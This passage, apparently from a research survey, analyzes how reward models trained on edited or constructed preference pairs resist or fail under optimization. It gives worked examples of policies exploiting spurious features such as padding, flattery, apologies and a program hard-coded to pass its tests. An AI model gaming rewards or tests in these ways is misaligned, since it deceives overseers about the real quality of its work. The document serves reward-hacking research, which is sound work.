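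Good accuracy with the second editor is harder to interpret, because language models write in similar ways. The classifier that Proebsting and Poliak trained on GPT-4's hypotheses dropped from 96 percent accuracy to 73 percent on Llama's and 68 percent on Mistral's, but with three labels both figures are still about twice what guessing would give. A reward model could therefore pass this test by using marks that both editors leave. Human editors or a simple script would make a more independent comparison.

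The last test uses natural flaws in the policy's own responses. People or a reliable checker identify the flawed responses, and the developer measures how often the reward model ranks a sound response above a flawed one. If the reward model does well on edited flaws but poorly on natural ones, it may have learned the marks left by editing, or the edits may have covered the wrong kinds of flaw. In their study of self-correction, Wu and colleagues counted only natural errors of kinds that their injector also produced, so unfamiliar kinds of error can't explain why models recognized so few of them.

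Li and colleagues' results show why it helps to run more than one test. Their reward models ranked a caption above a copy with one inserted error at least 93 percent of the time. But when the models picked the best of 16 captions, their picks mentioned objects that weren't there about as often as the policy's default caption did. The harmless edits had shown no general penalty for editing, so an edit mark is an unlikely cause. More likely, ordinary differences between the captions outweighed the effect of an inserted error, which lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set of 16.

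Training on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own verified successes and failures fixed part of this. The share of chosen captions with a missing object fell 5.1 points below that of the default captions. The same metric supplied some of the training labels, so this result shows that fewer objects were missing, not that the captions were more accurate overall. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, another benchmark for responses about images, dropped from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. A developer choosing between the two reward models by that score would have picked the one that was worse at selecting captions.

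### What the policy learns to avoid

A policy's own mistakes don't pass through the editor model, so they don't have its marks. Suppose that training on the falsified sunlight answers has left a reward model with a penalty of 4 points for "approximately" and only 0.3 points for a wrong travel time:

| Response begins | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| About eight minutes | Yes | 0 |
| About eighty minutes | No | −0.3 |
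| Approximately eight minutes | Yes | −4.0 |
| Approximately eighty minutes | No | −4.3 |

The training pairs contain only the first and last rows. On these pairs, the reward model gives the original a 98.7 percent chance of winning, and it would score just as well on new pairs from the same editor. For a policy that writes "about", the choice that matters is between the first two rows, where the correct answer has only a 57 percent chance of winning. The reward model also gives the false answer in the second row a 98 percent chance of beating the true answer in the third.

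A policy trained on these scores gains 4 points by dropping a word and 0.3 by correcting a fact, so it will probably drop the word first. Once none of its answers contain that word, a half-point bonus for length would let a longer false answer outscore a short true one.

The effect on style could be worse if the editor model and the policy come from the same family. The two models then write in largely the same style, so the reward model penalizes the policy's usual wording. To raise its score, the policy has to change that wording, which increases the KL penalty without making any answer more accurate.

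## What happens when a policy is optimized against the retrained reward model

A reward model that penalizes "approximately" but barely lowers its score for a wrong travel time can still do very well on test pairs. The fault becomes harmful once a policy is optimized against the scores, so the best evidence about constructed pairs comes from the policies that developers select or train using the resulting reward models. RRM, Crome and Kim and colleagues' length-controlled pairs all have such results. The policies probably did improve, but by less than the headline figures suggest, and none of the experiments optimized a policy far enough to show whether the improvement lasts.

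### Why a small flaw grows under optimization

Benchmark accuracy is an average over response pairs collected in advance, whereas optimization pushes a policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates most. Suppose that 1 percent of a policy's responses contain a phrase unrelated to quality, and that the reward model gives any response with the phrase its highest score. In about 2 percent of random pairs, exactly one response has the phrase. The reward model gets half of those pairs wrong, so the flaw lowers its accuracy by one percentage point.

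In best-of-n sampling, a response with the phrase wins whenever at least one of the n responses contains it. The probability of that is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 8 percent for n = 8, 47 percent for n = 64 and 98 percent for n = 405.

Reinforcement learning can also make the phrase more common. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. If responses otherwise score alike and $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of half a point for the phrase raises its share of responses from 1 percent to 60 percent, and a bonus of one point raises it to 99.6 percent.

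Benchmarks also differ from RLHF in the responses they test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on other models' responses may be misleading. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to performance in best-of-n sampling but is not sufficient for PPO, where the training set-up also matters. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than simply using the model itself.

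### The AlpacaEval results

Liu et al. and Kim et al. both used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to an opponent's. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. The estimate comes from a logistic regression with terms for the policy, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction.

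In each cell, the first figure is for the uncorrected reward model and the second for the retrained one.

| Method | Policy and optimization | Judge | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B, best-of-8 | GPT-4 | 36.87 → 47.68 | 50.14 → 53.19 | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 40.52 → 62.82 | 57.62 → 63.03 | 2,992 → 1,770 |
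| RRM | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | GPT-4 | 33.46 → 52.49 | 41.07 → 43.31 | 2,416 → 1,723 |
| Kim and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | Unclear | 18.97 → 37.18 | 28.45 → 32.55 | 2,048 → 1,118 |

The length-controlled rate rose by 11 to 22 points, but the raw rate rose by only 2 to 5, so most of the length-controlled gain comes from the adjustment for length.

Adjusting the win rate for length is reasonable because judge models tend to favour long answers, which puts a concise policy at a disadvantage. But the adjustment removes the same influence that the constructed pairs were meant to remove. Liu and colleagues describe length-controlled AlpacaEval as equivalent to their own method, except that it handles only length. A reward model that had learned only to ignore length would therefore do well on this measure.

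The raw figures seem more convincing to me, though they are small. A judge that favors long answers still preferred the retrained models' answers slightly more often, even though these were 29 to 45 percent shorter.

### What RRM adds to a correction for length

For the DPO results, Gemma-2-9B wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. Liu and colleagues repeated this with ODIN, which corrects only for length, and with a version of RRM trained without ties. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10, with no adjustment for length.

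| Reward model | MT-Bench: first turn | Second turn | Overall | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.02 | 6.33 | 7.27 | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.66 | 8.13 | 8.39 | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.70 | 7.87 | 8.31 | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.65 | 8.21 | 8.44 | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

ODIN gained about 15 points on the length-controlled rate and RRM gained 19, so correcting for length alone achieves most of RRM's gain. RRM's advantage is clearer on the raw rate, where ODIN fell below the ordinary reward model and RRM didn't. This may be because borrowed responses also weaken shortcuts other than length, but it could equally be because ODIN made answers too short for the judge.

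Leaving out ties lowered the length-controlled rate by less than a point and slightly raised the overall MT-Bench score, which suggests that nearly all the improvement comes from the pairs with one borrowed response. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so gaps of a tenth of a point between the last three rows mean little. The one-point gap between those rows and the ordinary model is more substantial, and much of it comes from the second turn, where the user asks a follow-up question.

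The comparison has no row for Gemma-2-9B before DPO, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from RRM improving the model and how much from the ordinary reward model making it worse.

### Shorter answers from a weak reward model

Kim and colleagues' result is harder to explain, because the policy trained against their retrained reward model reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.18 percent even though that reward model scored close to chance on RewardBench. Their version of ODIN also scored close to chance, but the policy trained against it reached only 12.19 percent, a difference that the RewardBench scores did not predict.

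The ODIN policy's answers were even shorter, at 1,026 on average, so brevity alone doesn't produce a high length-controlled rate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Kim and colleagues trained that policy with different software and settings, and it ended up worse than the supervised model it started from, which had a rate of 16.97 percent.

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Over three runs, the two retrained reward models gave length-controlled rates between 34.5 and 39.4 percent, while the uncorrected one gave between 16.9 and 20.3. (The paper's main results and appendix differ on which retrained model got 37.18 and which got 36.06, but this hardly matters.) One possible explanation is that a small policy makes fewer mistakes when it stops sooner. A policy trained with the old reward model and a plain length penalty would test that, but the paper doesn't include one.

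The paper also leaves the judge unclear, because it describes Llama-2-7B-chat as both the judge and the model that the policies compete against. In additional tests it replaces this model with Llama-3-8B, and the raw win rates fall sharply, from 28.45 to 3.36 percent for the uncorrected policy. A stronger opponent would explain such a drop much better than a stricter judge, so these models were probably the opponents and the judge is unnamed. Against Llama-3-8B, the better of the two retrained policies still had a higher win rate than the uncorrected one, at 6.25 versus 1.97 percent with length control but only 4.45 versus 3.36 percent without it.

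### Crome's selections in chat, mathematics and safety

Srivastava and colleagues sampled responses from Gemma-2-9B to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts and had Crome, RRM and a plain reward model each choose one response per prompt. All three were pairwise models, so each compared two responses, kept the winner and compared it with the next response until none were left. GPT-4 then compared the models' choices. The table gives the percentage of prompts each side won, and the rest were ties.

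| n | Crome wins | Plain model wins | Crome wins | RRM wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.08 | 13.85 | 28.03 | 14.13 |
| 8 | 34.32 | 17.24 | 34.36 | 17.19 |
| 16 | 39.93 | 20.54 | 41.14 | 20.40 |
| 32 | 44.79 | 21.88 | 45.46 | 22.01 |

Excluding ties, Crome beats the plain model in 66 to 67 percent of comparisons at every n, so its advantage holds steady as n increases. With ties included, its lead grows from 14 to 23 points because ties become rarer, presumably since two reward models seldom choose the same response from 32.

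The RRM columns are almost identical to the plain model's, so RRM did no better than ordinary training against the same competitor. RRM was clearly ahead in Liu and colleagues' tests, but mainly on the length-controlled rate. Srivastava and colleagues don't report length-controlled rates or answer lengths here, and they trained their RRM on a much smaller dataset. Either difference might explain the conflict.

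School mathematics problems have known answers, so their test on GSM8K doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Crome chose correctly more often than the other two at every n. The paper shows this only in a chart, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

All three reward models made the system less safe as the number of responses they could choose from (n) grew. On WildGuardTest, which includes harmful requests, a classifier counted how often the chosen response complied. Between n = 2 and n = 32, compliance rose from 32.8 to 42.1 percent with the plain model, from 32.5 to 41.7 percent with RRM, and from 32.2 to 39.4 percent with Crome. Srivastava and colleagues correctly emphasize that Crome's advantage grows with n, but their description makes the safety results sound more reassuring than they are.

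Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 7.6 to 6.0 percent with Crome. All three reward models therefore seem to favour compliance in general. With Crome's edits, compliance with harmful requests rose by 7.2 points instead of 9.4, about a quarter less.

### What a language model judge can miss

The judge and the reward model may make the same mistakes. GPT-4 judged the RRM and Crome policies. It also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, which provided all of Crome's original comparisons and nearly half of RRM's. A reward model can learn GPT-4's preferences from those ratings, and GPT-4 will then favor a policy whose responses match them.

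Let the reward model's score be $u + e$ and the judge's score $u + e'$, where $u$ is true quality and $e$ and $e'$ are their errors. If everything is normally distributed and quality is independent of both errors, each extra point of reward raises the judge's score on average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, e')}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The true gain is the same fraction without the covariance. If quality and both errors each have a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge's score rises by 0.75 points for every point of reward, but quality rises by only 0.5.

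Flattery is a likely example of a shared error, since the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did. If a corrected reward model led its policy to flatter users instead of padding its answers, a language model judge might well rate the new policy as better. Human judges, or problems with checkable answers, would provide more independent evidence.

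### How hard these experiments push

Best-of-n sampling doesn't take a policy far. The usual formula for its distance from the starting policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 2.5 for n = 32 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 16 would take about 24 million samples per prompt. The response also has to be one that the starting policy might plausibly have written, so best-of-n seldom reaches the strange text that reinforcement learning can discover.

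In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reward model ranked only responses that the policy wrote before DPO training began. If the policy had then drifted towards a new habit that the reward model overrates, no score would have reinforced it.

Only Kim and colleagues' experiment lets the policy respond to the reward model throughout training. They report results only for the finished policies, not how reward and quality changed along the way, so training may have stopped before or after quality peaked.

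### Plotting quality against distance

Comparing two reward models at a single point can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose both follow Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$ with $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Reward model A has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, while B, trained with constructed pairs, has $\alpha = 1.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$. B is less accurate on ordinary responses but better protected at larger $d$.

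| Distance $d$ | True quality with A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (best-of-8) | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| 1.78 (best-of-64) | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| 2.24 (best-of-405) | 1.97 | 2.33 |
| 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 |

The constructed pairs appear harmful at n = 8 and appear to make little difference at n = 64. The size of their benefit is visible only in the last row. A remedy could also show the opposite pattern, helping at small n and failing badly at large n.

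A convincing test would train two reward models from the same base model on the same comparisons, adding constructed pairs for only one of them. It would optimize a policy against each over several runs, continuing well past the point where the ordinary reward model starts to fail, and plot both the reward and an independent measure of quality against the policy's distance from its starting point. A third reward model, trained with the same number of extra ordinary comparisons instead of constructed pairs, would show whether the type of data matters or only the amount.

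If the independent measure is a gold reward model that also favors long answers, a successful correction for length will lower the policy's score. The gold model should at least pass tests for the bias that the pairs target, and people should check a sample of its scores.

Several recent studies make the relevant measurements, but for remedies other than training on corrupted or edited responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) samples up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and tracks the scores from each reward model and a gold model. Of the three reward models compared, the ordinary one gave its own choices the highest scores, but the gold model scored those choices lowest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the number of sampled responses beyond which the true reward starts to fall, which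 would be useful to report for any retrained reward model.

For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the policy's distance from its starting point every 50 steps. It also measures the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's current responses, which is how often the reward model agrees with the gold model. A reward model trained on constructed pairs should keep more of this accuracy as that distance grows.

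### The closest existing tests

No published study seems to have plotted these curves for RRM, Crome or Kim and colleagues' pairs, in either short or long reinforcement learning runs. Two studies come fairly close, using related kinds of training data.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, corrupt responses by swapping characters, words or tokens and by inserting unrelated sentences. They don't label the corrupted version $\tilde y$ as the loser. They add a penalty proportional to

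$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

which is zero as soon as the corrupted version no longer outscores the original. This avoids the ever-growing penalty on edit marks that one-sided edits can cause. It also means that the reward model doesn't have to rank the original higher, so the penalty would be too weak for teaching it about false facts.

Tamber and colleagues report that reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking and produced better-aligned policies. But their recommended combined method also disturbs the network's internal representation of each token, so the gains can't be attributed to the edits alone. They left out paraphrases because paraphrasing had done little to improve robustness.

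*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* comes closest to the full test. It trains 8-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also trains a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. To create additional training pairs, it uses these responses as the losers and above-average responses from the ordinary policy as the winners. This method finds flaws without anyone having to choose them beforehand, as editing responses requires.

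About 1,000 such pairs per round, over two rounds, were enough to make this kind of attack fail. According to the paper, RLHF could then run for three times as many steps without signs of reward hacking. RRM and Crome lack this sort of result, but the number of steps doesn't measure how far the policy moved. If the policy also moved more slowly under the new reward model, some of the extra steps would only have brought it to the point where hacking used to begin.

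Even long training against a reward model can leave some of its weaknesses undiscovered. The researchers also trained a policy against an ordinary reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. On held-out prompts, only 7.6 percent of its responses got a higher score from the reward model than a response that the gold model preferred. The policy trained specifically to find such failures found one every time.

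## Which exploits these pairs remove and which they cannot anticipate

An adversarial policy can find a reward model's flaws without a list of what to look for, but a developer who edits responses has to choose the edits beforehand. The resulting pairs constrain only how the reward model scores those kinds of edits and whatever else it generalizes to from them. Researchers can calculate the direct effect with a simple model, but they have to test how much generalizes, because that depends on how a large network represents text.

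### When two of three shortcuts are gone

Suppose that a reward model scores

$$r = q + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c,$$

where $q$ is quality and the other features are spurious, say padding ($a$), jargon ($b$) and needless apologies ($c$). A policy moves a fixed distance in the direction that raises the reward fastest. It then changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so each feature's contribution to the reward gain is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares are 1 for quality and 0.25 for each spurious feature, which means that $0.75/1.75$, or 43 percent, of the gain comes from spurious features.

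If constructed pairs bring the weights on padding and jargon to zero, that share falls to $0.25/1.25$, or 20 percent. The table gives the changes for a move of length 1, including the case where quality can't rise further.

| Reward model | Rise in quality | Rise in apologies | Reward gain from spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.38 | 43% |
| Padding and jargon neutralized | 0.89 | 0.45 | 20% |
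| Original, quality at its maximum | 0 | 0.58 | 100% |
| Padding and jargon neutralized, quality at its maximum | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

The pairs clearly help in the first two rows, where quality rises by 18 percent more than before, but apologies also rise by 18 percent more. Once quality reaches its maximum, all of the remaining gain comes from apologies, and the policy adds 73 percent more of them than it would with the original reward model. Many prompts have such a maximum. For example, once an answer about sunlight gives the right travel time and the reason for it, little is left to improve.

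This is a simple case of the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about, but whether it happens depends on how the developer limits the optimization. If the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, a move of length $d$ produces a KL divergence of $d^2/2$. A developer who stops at a set KL divergence therefore gets the figures in the table. With a fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best policy raises each feature by its weight divided by $\beta$, so apologies rise by $0.5/\beta$ both before and after the fix. The policy ends up closer to its starting point after the fix, and apologies increase only if the developer responds by optimizing harder.

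Edited pairs also teach the reward model about a feature only within the range they cover. Ties between answers of 50 and 100 words teach it little about answers of 1,000 words, and Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mostly to responses unlike the training data.

### How an edit can change weights on other features

A network doesn't store flattery and apologies as separate numbers, so training on one can change how it scores the other. Suppose a reward model represents each response by two internal numbers and gives each a weight of 0.5. Adding flattery raises the first number by 1. The developer then trains the model on tie pairs that differ only in flattery, which brings the weight on the first number to zero.

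| Edit | Change in the two internal numbers | Bonus before the ties | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Apology | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Needless warning | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brusque tone | −0.6, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The ties remove the bonus for flattery. They also remove nearly half of the bonus for apologies, even though they contain no apologies. They have no effect on the reward for needless warnings, and they increase the reward for a brusque tone because they remove the weight that counted against it. A developer who checks only the edited feature would miss the changes to apologies and tone.

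Edits to quality can also change the weights on other features, because they change how much of the original labels each feature explains. Suppose that in every original pair one response is more accurate, more complete and longer, and wins 80 percent of the time. The three weights must then add up to 1.39, the log-odds of 80 percent, and training from zero makes each of them 0.46. The developer then adds pairs in which the responses are identical except that the loser contains a false fact. These pairs raise the weight on accuracy, and training lowers the other two weights to keep fitting the original pairs. When the weight on accuracy reaches 1.39, the other two are zero.

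So the reward model has stopped rewarding length, although no edit changed the length of a response. A designer who edits only quality attributes hopes for this effect. But the model has also stopped rewarding completeness, which followed the same pattern as length in the original pairs. Editing completeness as well would prevent this, which is a good reason to edit several quality attributes, as Crome does. As in the two-weight model, a developer still needs ties to hold the weight on length at zero.

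### Evidence that protection spreads

Crome, whose edits target only quality attributes, provides the best evidence of protection against exploits the edits did not target. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on 23 of the alterations in reWordBench, such as typos and added quotation marks. The pairwise model based on Gemma-2-9B was more accurate than both RRM and the plain reward model on 21 of them. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B made the edits, Crome was still ahead on 18.

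Crome was also more accurate on the unaltered pairs, so part of this lead does not come from resisting the alterations. The table compares average accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.22 | 59.97 | 21.25 |
| RRM | 82.54 | 64.68 | 17.86 |
| Crome, Gemini edits | 87.84 | 72.71 | 15.13 |
| Crome, Gemma edits | 85.15 | 67.90 | 17.25 |

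With Gemini's edits, Crome leads RRM by 5.3 points on the original pairs and 8 on the altered ones, so its accuracy drops by 2.7 points less than RRM's. It also drops by 6.1 points less than the plain model's. With Gemma's edits, Crome's drop is only 0.6 points smaller than RRM's, so nearly all of that version's lead over RRM comes from judging ordinary responses better. Better judgment of ordinary responses is useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence that Crome made the reward model ignore features that nobody listed.

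The quality edits don't explain all of the improvement, because Crome's ties also helped. The version whose ties used rewritten losing responses beat RRM on reWordBench by 12.5 percent. Ties made from whole responses contain many differences at once, including some that no designer would think to list, so these ties may be why the protection is broad.

A reward model that does well on reWordBench may still be exploitable. The benchmark checks only rankings, so a reward model that gives two extra points to any response in quotation marks still passes when both responses have them. A policy could gain those two points by putting all its responses in quotation marks.

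Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that Crome may not generalize to spurious features drastically different from those its training pairs cover, and they call this an open empirical question.

Two results from earlier sections support transfer. Wu and colleagues' penalty on paraphrases also made reward models more robust to other kinds of alterations. Wei and colleagues made policies less likely to repeat users' political views by training them on claims unrelated to politics.

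### Evidence that it doesn't

Bharadwaj and colleagues cite a study of language understanding, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022), for the point that counterfactual examples sometimes fail because they lack diversity. The study examined the kind of data that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. In the example with three weights, adding more false facts would not have helped completeness, because the edits would all have been of the same kind.

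Training on the OffsetBias pairs, in which a polished response loses because it is off-topic or contains an error, does not seem to teach a reward model to distrust polish in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models that had all trained on the Skywork collection, which includes these pairs. Before any further training, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs about jargon and more than half of those about vagueness.

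Annotators showed only a slight preference for jargon in Skywork's ordinary comparisons, choosing the response that used it 54.4 percent of the time when the other didn't. On the edited test pairs, the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A slight skew in the data can evidently become a stronger preference in the model, and the OffsetBias pairs didn't prevent this.

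OffsetBias may have narrowed the gap between how the models and people rate jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a version without it, and it was only one of several datasets in the collection. Their results show only that counterexamples about irrelevance and errors weren't enough to close the gap.

These findings are compatible with Crome's. Typos and stray punctuation are rarely associated with better answers in preference data, so a reward model loses little accuracy by ignoring them. Technical vocabulary often does accompany expertise, so a model that ignored it would predict some of the original labels less accurately. If this explains the different results, transfer should be weakest for the features that a policy would gain most by exploiting.

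### Using the reward model's scores to find its failures

A developer can also use the reward model's own scores to guide the search for responses it scores wrongly. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes one such method, REFORM, which searches for good responses that the reward model scores below bad ones and bad responses that it scores above good ones.

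To produce a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model that has learned to write the kind of response annotators preferred. At each step this model proposes its most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each candidate added, and REFORM chooses

$$\arg\min_{v}\big[\,r(x, y_{<i}v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})\,\big],$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate token and $\pi$ gives its probability. The second term keeps the text readable by making improbable tokens costly. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour improbable tokens, but the surrounding text makes the purpose clear.)

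Suppose that the language model is in the middle of a refusal and has three candidates. REFORM takes the one with the lowest total.

| Next token | Probability | Reward | Total at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Total at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| "this" | 0.30 | 1.5 | **2.10** | 1.62 |
| A misspelling | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.50 | **0.66** |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ it chooses an ordinary word that happens to get a lower score from the reward model. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it chooses the misspelling, which exposes a larger error in the reward model but makes the response worse.

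To generate bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, and chooses tokens that raise the reward. In both cases the reward model has to score unfinished text, although it was trained on complete responses. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this approximation, which earlier researchers found good enough in practice.

REFORM applies the search to the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, on the grounds that these influence training most. This is almost the opposite of Crome's filter, which drops pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently. But REFORM keeps a new response only if it reverses the ranking, so the new pairs are still ones that the reward model gets wrong. A good response that scored too low becomes the winner in a pair with the original loser, and a bad response that scored too high becomes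 the loser in a pair with the original winner. REFORM then trains a new reward model from scratch on the original and new pairs together.

The steered responses are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. If both cases are about equally common, the odd wording that steering produces doesn't predict the label, which avoids the worst of the problem with edit marks.

### What the search found

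Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models based on Mistral 7B, using two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They compared it with random edits and with edits by a language model prompted to change specified attributes. Those methods found bad responses that scored too high about as well as REFORM did, or better, but only REFORM found good responses that scored too low. Such failures depend on the particular reward model, so a list of attributes chosen without regard to its scores easily misses them.

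Some failures would be hard to guess. For a question about stealing personal data, REFORM produced a harmful answer full of misspellings. The reward model scored it 6.03, compared with 3.38 for the response annotators preferred. A developer might add typos to a perturbation family to make sure they don't lower a score, but would hardly expect them to raise it.

The labels are less certain than those of a well-checked edit, because they depend on which language model wrote the response. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The response annotators chose suggests glitter or confetti, and the one they rejected suggests dirt, cat litter and vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's supposedly good response is a rambling refusal with several garbled words. Labelling it as better than the rejected response is defensible because it is safer, but training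 on such a pair also teaches the reward model not to penalise garbled text and to reward refusing a mostly harmless question. Pathmanathan and Huang trained on the generated responses directly, and suggest that developers could have people label them first.

The test of the retrained reward models used another language model to pad responses, capitalize harmful words, repeat harmful phrases or misspell harmful words. On average, these changes lowered accuracy less than they had with the original reward models, but the retrained models did slightly worse than the originals when harmful words were capitalized.

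Accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed. It fell from 63.28 to 62.69 percent on HH-RLHF and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on BeaverTails, or about three and nine pairs out of 512. This required keeping the original comparisons in the training data. When the team trained the finished BeaverTails reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.51 percent, close to chance.

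A Gemini model rated policies selected or trained with the new BeaverTails reward model as slightly less harmful. The tests used best-of-16, DPO and PPO with early stopping. These methods are unlikely to move a policy far from its starting point, so the tests don't show whether REFORM delays overoptimization.

### Searching compared with fixed edits

In the example with three shortcuts, REFORM could find the bonus for apologies even if no one had suspected it. The language model that writes bad responses would generate an apology as one of several probable continuations, the reward model would score it highly, and the response would enter the training data as the rejected one in a pair. This works only if the apology is among the probable next tokens. A policy trained for a long time with reinforcement learning can produce text that neither of REFORM's language models would generate.

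REFORM finds failures of the old reward model, but retraining may create new ones. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their reward models are robust in general, and they note that generating every possible failure may be infeasible. REFORM also doesn't identify why a failure occurs. If a misspelled answer gets a high score, the reward model may be rewarding the misspellings, or it may be failing to detect the misspelled harmful words.

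Fixed edits answer that question better because the developer knows what changed, so the two methods work well together. A developer could run the search, have people read the failures, turn a suspected cause into an edit, and check whether that edit alone changes the score. If it does, the developer can add it to the perturbation family and apply it to thousands of responses with reliable labels.

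The adversarial policy in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* takes more training than steering one token at a time, but it can produce responses that differ more from ordinary text.

### Separating useful information inside the model

Some recent methods restrict the information used to compute the reward, so they don't need a list of features. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the network's representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second output layer is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to keep everything relevant to the reward in the first part and leave length, tone and other irrelevant features in the second.

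However, the labels are still the only evidence of what is relevant. If longer responses tend to win, length helps predict the labels. The preference loss then favors encoding length in the part that determines the reward, and the second output layer favors removing it from the other part. A further penalty limits how much information the reward can use, which should remove weak cues but may not remove strong ones.

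CausalRM did better in tests than this argument suggests. The researchers put a stock opening phrase in front of 80 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones, trained on the result, and then added the phrase to test responses at random. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs fell 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. On mathematics problems similar to the training data, a policy trained with PPO against CausalRM got 74.0 percent right, compared with 67.8 percent for one trained against the ordinary model. But the tests of whether CausalRM ignores spurious features cover only length and this planted phrase, both of which developers already know to look for.

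Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure instead how much a response reveals about its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A large reconstruction error $s$ suggests that the response has drifted off-topic or contains a lot of material unrelated to the question. The reward model's loss becomes

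$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the correction. In the ideal case, this lowers each response's reward by $ks$. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22 to 86.83 percent with a 9-billion-parameter model.

The decoder identified the original response rather than a stylistic rewrite 87.7 percent of the time, but it distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones only about half the time, so it measures relevance but little else about quality. It can infer the question as easily from the wrong answer that sunlight takes eighty minutes to reach Earth as from the correct one. A safe refusal can also look less relevant than a harmful answer, so Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set amount.

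Both methods could reduce the number of stylistic features a developer has to list, and both can train on the same pairs, but neither replaces edits that show the reward model which facts are wrong.

### Exploits outside the text

All of these methods assume that the exploit changes something the reward model reads, which isn't always true. *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, deals with code that passes its tests without solving the task.

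Suppose a policy has to write a program that adds two numbers, and the tests check whether 2 and 3 give 5 and whether 10 and 4 give 14. A program that returns 5 when the first number is 2 and 14 otherwise passes both. If the reward is the share of tests passed, there is no learned reward model for constructed pairs to correct. Better tests can catch this exploit. For example, a hidden test with 1 and 1 would expose the program, because it would return 14 instead of 2.

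If a reward model does read the program, a developer could pair the program with a real solution and label it the loser. It would then be an ordinary corrupted negative, like the code in which McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs. Text edits can therefore cover some forms of this exploit.

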